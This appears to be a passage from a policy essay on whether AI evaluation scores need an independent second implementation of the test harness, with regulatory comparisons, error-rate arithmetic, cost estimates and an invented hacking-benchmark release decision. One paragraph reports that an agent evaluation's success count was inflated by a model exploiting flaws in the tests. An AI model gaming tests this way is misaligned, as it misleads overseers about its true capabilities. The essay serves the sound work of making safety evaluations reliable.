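The code separately requires evaluation by outsiders who do not depend on the company financially or otherwise. It excuses a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or whose new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. To claim the second exemption, the company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on some quick benchmarks. A harness error that lowered the new model's scores could therefore help exempt it from the outside evaluation that might have found the error. The code requires companies to leave a safety margin for measurement errors, but they would have to guess how large an undiscovered error might be.

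The code also asks companies to pay for enough engineering time to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. Those are the dangerous bugs in a test of hacking ability, but in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the dangerous bugs are the ones that make the score too high.

American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on how to choose, run and report benchmarks. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the draft has a section on debugging and suggests publishing results for each question. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

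The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of AI safety institutes, built on that draft in July with *Best Practice* (2026), which is written for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends established frameworks such as Inspect, partly because they reduce the risk of errors in custom code. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact version of their code, and check early results against the developer's scores.

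That last check is weak if evaluators follow the guidance literally, because it uses an exploratory set of questions, and the guidance suggests using two to five. Suppose a developer reports 72%, and a fault in the outside harness halves the model's score to 36%. On five questions, the model would still get at least three right about 25% of the time, and that result would look normal. The guidance also leaves agent evaluations, which have the most complicated harnesses, to other documents.

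The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, comes closest to recommending a reimplementation. It describes "replication testing", in which outsiders repeat an evaluation, usually because the result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The group notes that outsiders may find errors in the original testing when they follow the documented procedure. But they could follow it using the company's own code, and the group presents replication as an option. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a disclosure standard, proposes what developers should report about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. Better reports would give a second team more to work from.

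US lawmakers have concentrated on who does the checking. In July, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release, so an evaluation score could have direct legal consequences. The White House has separately given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

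Companies and campaigners also disagree about how independent the evaluators should be. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations (2026) ask for mandatory, independent audits and do not mention payment.

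| Rule or proposal | Outside evaluators | Reproducibility | Separately written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Required, with exceptions | Required, using the same code | Not required |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Among the intended readers | Suggests sharing results and transcripts | None mentioned |
| International Network's guidance | Written for them | Logs, settings and code version | Not required; favours shared frameworks |
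| Frontier Model Forum | Optional | Optional, for important results | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audits from 2028 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Federal bills | Evaluations overseen by a new regulator | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Neither the EU code's rules on model evaluation nor the International Network's guidance requires anyone to write the evaluation code a second time. Published summaries of the NIST draft, the Illinois law and the federal bills don't mention such a requirement either.

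### What agreement is worth

Whether requiring an independent reimplementation is worthwhile depends on how much agreement between two harnesses proves. Suppose each harness has a 20% chance of a material error (one large enough to affect a decision). This number is illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rate. Suppose also that two correct harnesses always agree, two wrong ones agree on the same wrong score, and a correct harness and a wrong one always disagree.

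Let r be the chance that the second harness is wrong when the first one is. In 1,000 such pairs, the first harness is wrong 200 times, and both are wrong 200r times. Each harness is wrong on its own 200(1 − r) times, so both are right in the remaining 600 + 200r pairs. The chance that the score is wrong, given that the harnesses agree, is therefore

200r / (200r + 600 + 200r) = r / (3 + 2r).

| r | Both wrong | Both right | Disagree | Chance that an agreed score is wrong |
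|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 40 | 640 | 320 | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| 50% | 100 | 700 | 200 | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| 80% | 160 | 760 | 80 | 160/920 = 17.4% |

If the two harnesses' errors are independent, agreement between them cuts the chance of a wrong score from 20% to about 6%, but if the second harness is wrong 80% of the time when the first one is, agreement barely reduces that chance.

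The disagreements are more useful, because they expose 160 of the first harness's 200 errors if errors are independent, 100 if r is 50%, and 40 if r is 80%. They also include an equal number of cases in which only the new harness is wrong, so investigators should expect the original score to be right in about half of the disagreements.

The coincident-failure rates of 1.8% for student programs and 15% for AI agents' programs are not good estimates of r, because they count failures on single inputs by programs written from a carefully corrected specification. Two harnesses may also share an answer key, a software library or an ambiguous description, and r is 100% for an error in a shared answer key.

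The assumption that two wrong harnesses always agree is pessimistic. If they agreed only half the time, the three percentages in the last column would fall to 3.0%, 6.7% and 9.5%. But the assumption that one wrong harness always causes a visible disagreement is optimistic, because chance variation between runs can hide an error of several points.

### Rewrite, standardise, publish or audit

The best argument for requiring a second implementation is that companies have little reason to search for errors that make their models look good or safe. A second implementation can also catch errors that nobody thought to look for. However, requiring one costs money, delays releases and can introduce new bugs. A hurried second team may also adjust its harness until the scores match and then stop looking for errors, which would make the requirement a formality.

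The International Network's guidance favours working on shared, well-tested software. Many users will find more bugs than one team, and their scores will be easier to compare. Suppose wide use has cut the chance of a material error in a shared harness from 20% to 10%. Two ordinary harnesses, with every disagreement correctly resolved, would still leave an error in 20% × r of scores, which is less than 10% only if r is below 50%. A shared harness is therefore often the better choice for routine scores, even though its remaining faults affect everyone who uses it, as with sacreBLEU.

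A standard harness can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest credible set-up for measuring a model's full ability. In OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant information. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline for its models through Codex, its coding agent. Many people use the models this way, but a fault in Codex could then affect both OpenAI's scores and the outside evaluators' scores.

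Others would rather have evaluators publish their records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls for standard log formats and a public register of the problems found in each benchmark. Publishing records takes little effort, and many people can re-score them, as Liu did with HAL's. Rollout Cards would make re-scoring easier. Reading the records can also reveal problems that two harnesses would share. OpenAI reports that METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and removing those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. A second harness with the same tasks and success criteria would probably have counted those runs as successes too.

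But no one has to read published records, and outsiders may not find an error until long after the release. Some records are also too sensitive to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, advises withholding details that could enable misuse or undermine the evaluation.

Another option is to pay outside auditors to run each model twice, once in the company's set-up and once in a standard one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the auditing organisation AVERI, recommends that auditors use criteria fixed in advance but choose their own methods. It also says they should confirm that the tested system is the one the company deploys, which a second implementation does not establish by itself.

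An auditor who runs the company's code will reproduce its errors, though. If the standard set-up gives a different score, the cause could be an error or better tools. Money can also compromise the audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

Most scores need only a shared harness and published records. A second implementation is worth adding for the few scores that important decisions depend on, and an auditor could write it.

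### What a second implementation costs

Re-scoring saved outputs is cheap, but new runs can be expensive, especially with agents. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the second team attempts each one four times, and a million tokens cost $1. The 800 attempts would cost up to $8,000 with a budget of 10 million tokens each, or up to $80,000 with 100 million. The larger budget may be necessary. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute in which this tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%.

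Staff time may cost more than the model runs. AI agents can write a first version of the code quickly, but people still have to clarify the specification and find out why the two implementations disagree. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. Starting the second implementation after the first score is ready could delay a release by a similar period. Starting both at the same time from the same specification would avoid most of that delay.

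When test items are private, reimplementation also risks leaking them, and future models may then learn the answers. NIST's testing programme AITE keeps its test data hidden from the models for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The second team can write its harness using invented items in the same format, and whoever holds the real items can then run the harness on them. This protects the questions but makes disagreements harder to trace, so at least one person from the second team should be allowed to inspect the disputed items under supervision.

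Someone must also maintain the second harness if the evaluation will be repeated. Every change to the specification has to go into both programs, or they will no longer implement the same evaluation. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish bug fixes from changes to an evaluation's design. If a bug fix affects only grading, re-scoring saved outputs with both programs would usually be enough. A design change requires new runs. If the evaluation will happen only once, the second team can archive its code.

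A rough calculation shows when all this is worth paying for. Let p be the chance that the first harness has a material error, q the chance that correcting it would change the decision, and L the cost of a wrong decision. A second implementation that costs C is worthwhile if

C < p × (1 − r) × q × L.

With p = 20%, r = 50% and q = 50%, the right-hand side is 5% of L, so a $100,000 check would pay for itself if a wrong decision would cost more than $2 million. These inputs are also illustrative. A requirement should not cover every score, because when no plausible correction could change the decision, q is close to zero and the money is better spent elsewhere.

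### Five conditions for a requirement

A rule needs conditions that a regulator or auditor can test. NASA uses integrity levels to match checking to consequences, and the following conditions do something similar for evaluation scores:

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A release or a legal threshold depends on the score | A written rule would lead to a different decision if the score were different |
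| The margin is small | The score is within 15 percentage points of the threshold |
| The code is complex | It includes a scaffold, a simulated user, an AI judge or a statistical fit |
| Errors would be invisible | Existing checks miss at least one of ten faults that someone has deliberately planted |
| A written specification exists | A programmer outside the team can find every setting in it without reading the code |

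The 15-point margin is a judgement. It would have covered the error of about 6 points in Singapore's mathematics harness and HAL's grading error of about 13 points. It would not have covered the failed re-scores of τ²-bench, which lowered scores by at least 59 points, but an error of that size is easier to notice. For a metric that is not a percentage, such as a time horizon, the margin would have to be a ratio.

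The planted faults should be ones that leave the score believable, such as skipping the grader in a tenth of the episodes. If the existing checks catch all ten faults, a full reimplementation adds less. The test can miss unfamiliar kinds of fault, so passing it does not prove that the harness is correct.

If only the specification is missing, the company should have to write one before it relies on the score. Otherwise it could avoid the requirement by documenting its evaluation badly. Without a specification, a gap between the scores would be weak evidence about either program.

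If any other condition isn't met, checks that take less work are usually enough. A team can work out a few cases by hand, run the metric on simulated data with a known answer, or re-score saved outputs with a second grader.

### A protocol for accepting the score

The second team should receive the specification, the test items or a realistic sample, and access to the same version of the model through the same provider. It should not see the original code, scores or graded outputs until it has frozen its own code. The two harnesses should not import the same answer parser or grader. If an AI model writes the second harness, it should not be one that helped write the first.

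The reimplementing team should put its questions about the specification in writing, and both teams should receive the answers, as the students in the Knight–Leveson experiment did. Each answer becomes part of the specification. The reimplementing team also lists every choice it made where the specification gave no guidance.

After that, the teams compare their work in stages:

| Comparison | Tolerated difference |
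|---|---|
| Both graders, on the same saved outputs | None, on any item |
| Both metrics, on the same grades | None beyond rounding |
| Fresh runs of both harnesses | What chance can explain, calculated in advance from repeated runs of one harness |

If an AI judge grades the outputs, both programs should use the same saved verdicts for the first two comparisons, so that any remaining difference must come from the code. People should also grade a sample separately to check the judge, and read some outputs on which the two graders agree.

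Each team proposes a cause for every difference, and an arbiter whom both teams accepted beforehand decides. If a program violates the specification, its team corrects it. If the specification is ambiguous, its owner has to clarify it, but the owner may be the company that wants to release the model. The protocol should therefore state in advance that, until the arbiter rules, the release decision will be based on the reading less favourable to release. If the teams used different but legitimate settings, they report both scores, each with its settings. The teams then publish the list of differences, with any dangerous details removed.

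### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a fixed set of 200 hacking tasks. In each task, the model must find a secret code within a token limit. The company runs its new model on every task four times, and the model succeeds in 368 of the 800 attempts, or 46.0%.

Random variation between runs would not be a concern by itself. Any two runs differ on about 36 tasks, so the number solved in one run has a variance of about 18. The average of four runs has a variance of 18/4 = 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.1 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 43.9% to 48.1%, entirely below the threshold.

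All five conditions hold. A written rule depends on the score, which is 4 points from the threshold. The harness includes a scaffold, and the checks on it missed three of ten planted faults. The specification is complete enough for an outsider to find every setting, although one turns out to be ambiguous. The company therefore commissions a second implementation.

The two graders give different verdicts on 41 of the 800 saved attempts. In 24 of them, the model submitted the right code before the limit, but the company's harness ended the attempt without running its grader. In another five, the new grader accepted a code with the wrong capitalization, although the specification requires an exact match. Both teams correct their programs, and the score rises to 392/800, or 49.0%.

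The last 12 attempts are ambiguous because the model submitted the right code in the same step in which it crossed the token limit, and the specification does not cover this case. If they count as successes, the score is 404/800, or 50.5%, and the company has to add safeguards. The arbiter counts them because the promise concerns what the model can do for an attacker, and crossing the limit in the final step would not stop the attacker.

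The second team then runs its own harness four times with the clarified rule and gets 412 successes out of 800, or 51.5%. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to 2 × √36 = 12 tasks between two single runs, or 6 tasks between two averages of four runs. The teams' averages are 101 and 103 tasks, so the gap of two is within the limit. Both averages are above the threshold of 100, so the company adds the safeguards.

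While reading attempts on which the graders agreed, the teams also find a task that no model could solve because a file is corrupted. Comparing the two harnesses would not have revealed the problem, because both had counted all four attempts at the task as failures. Removing the task raises the score on the company's saved attempts from 50.5% to 404/796, or 50.8%, which does not change the decision.
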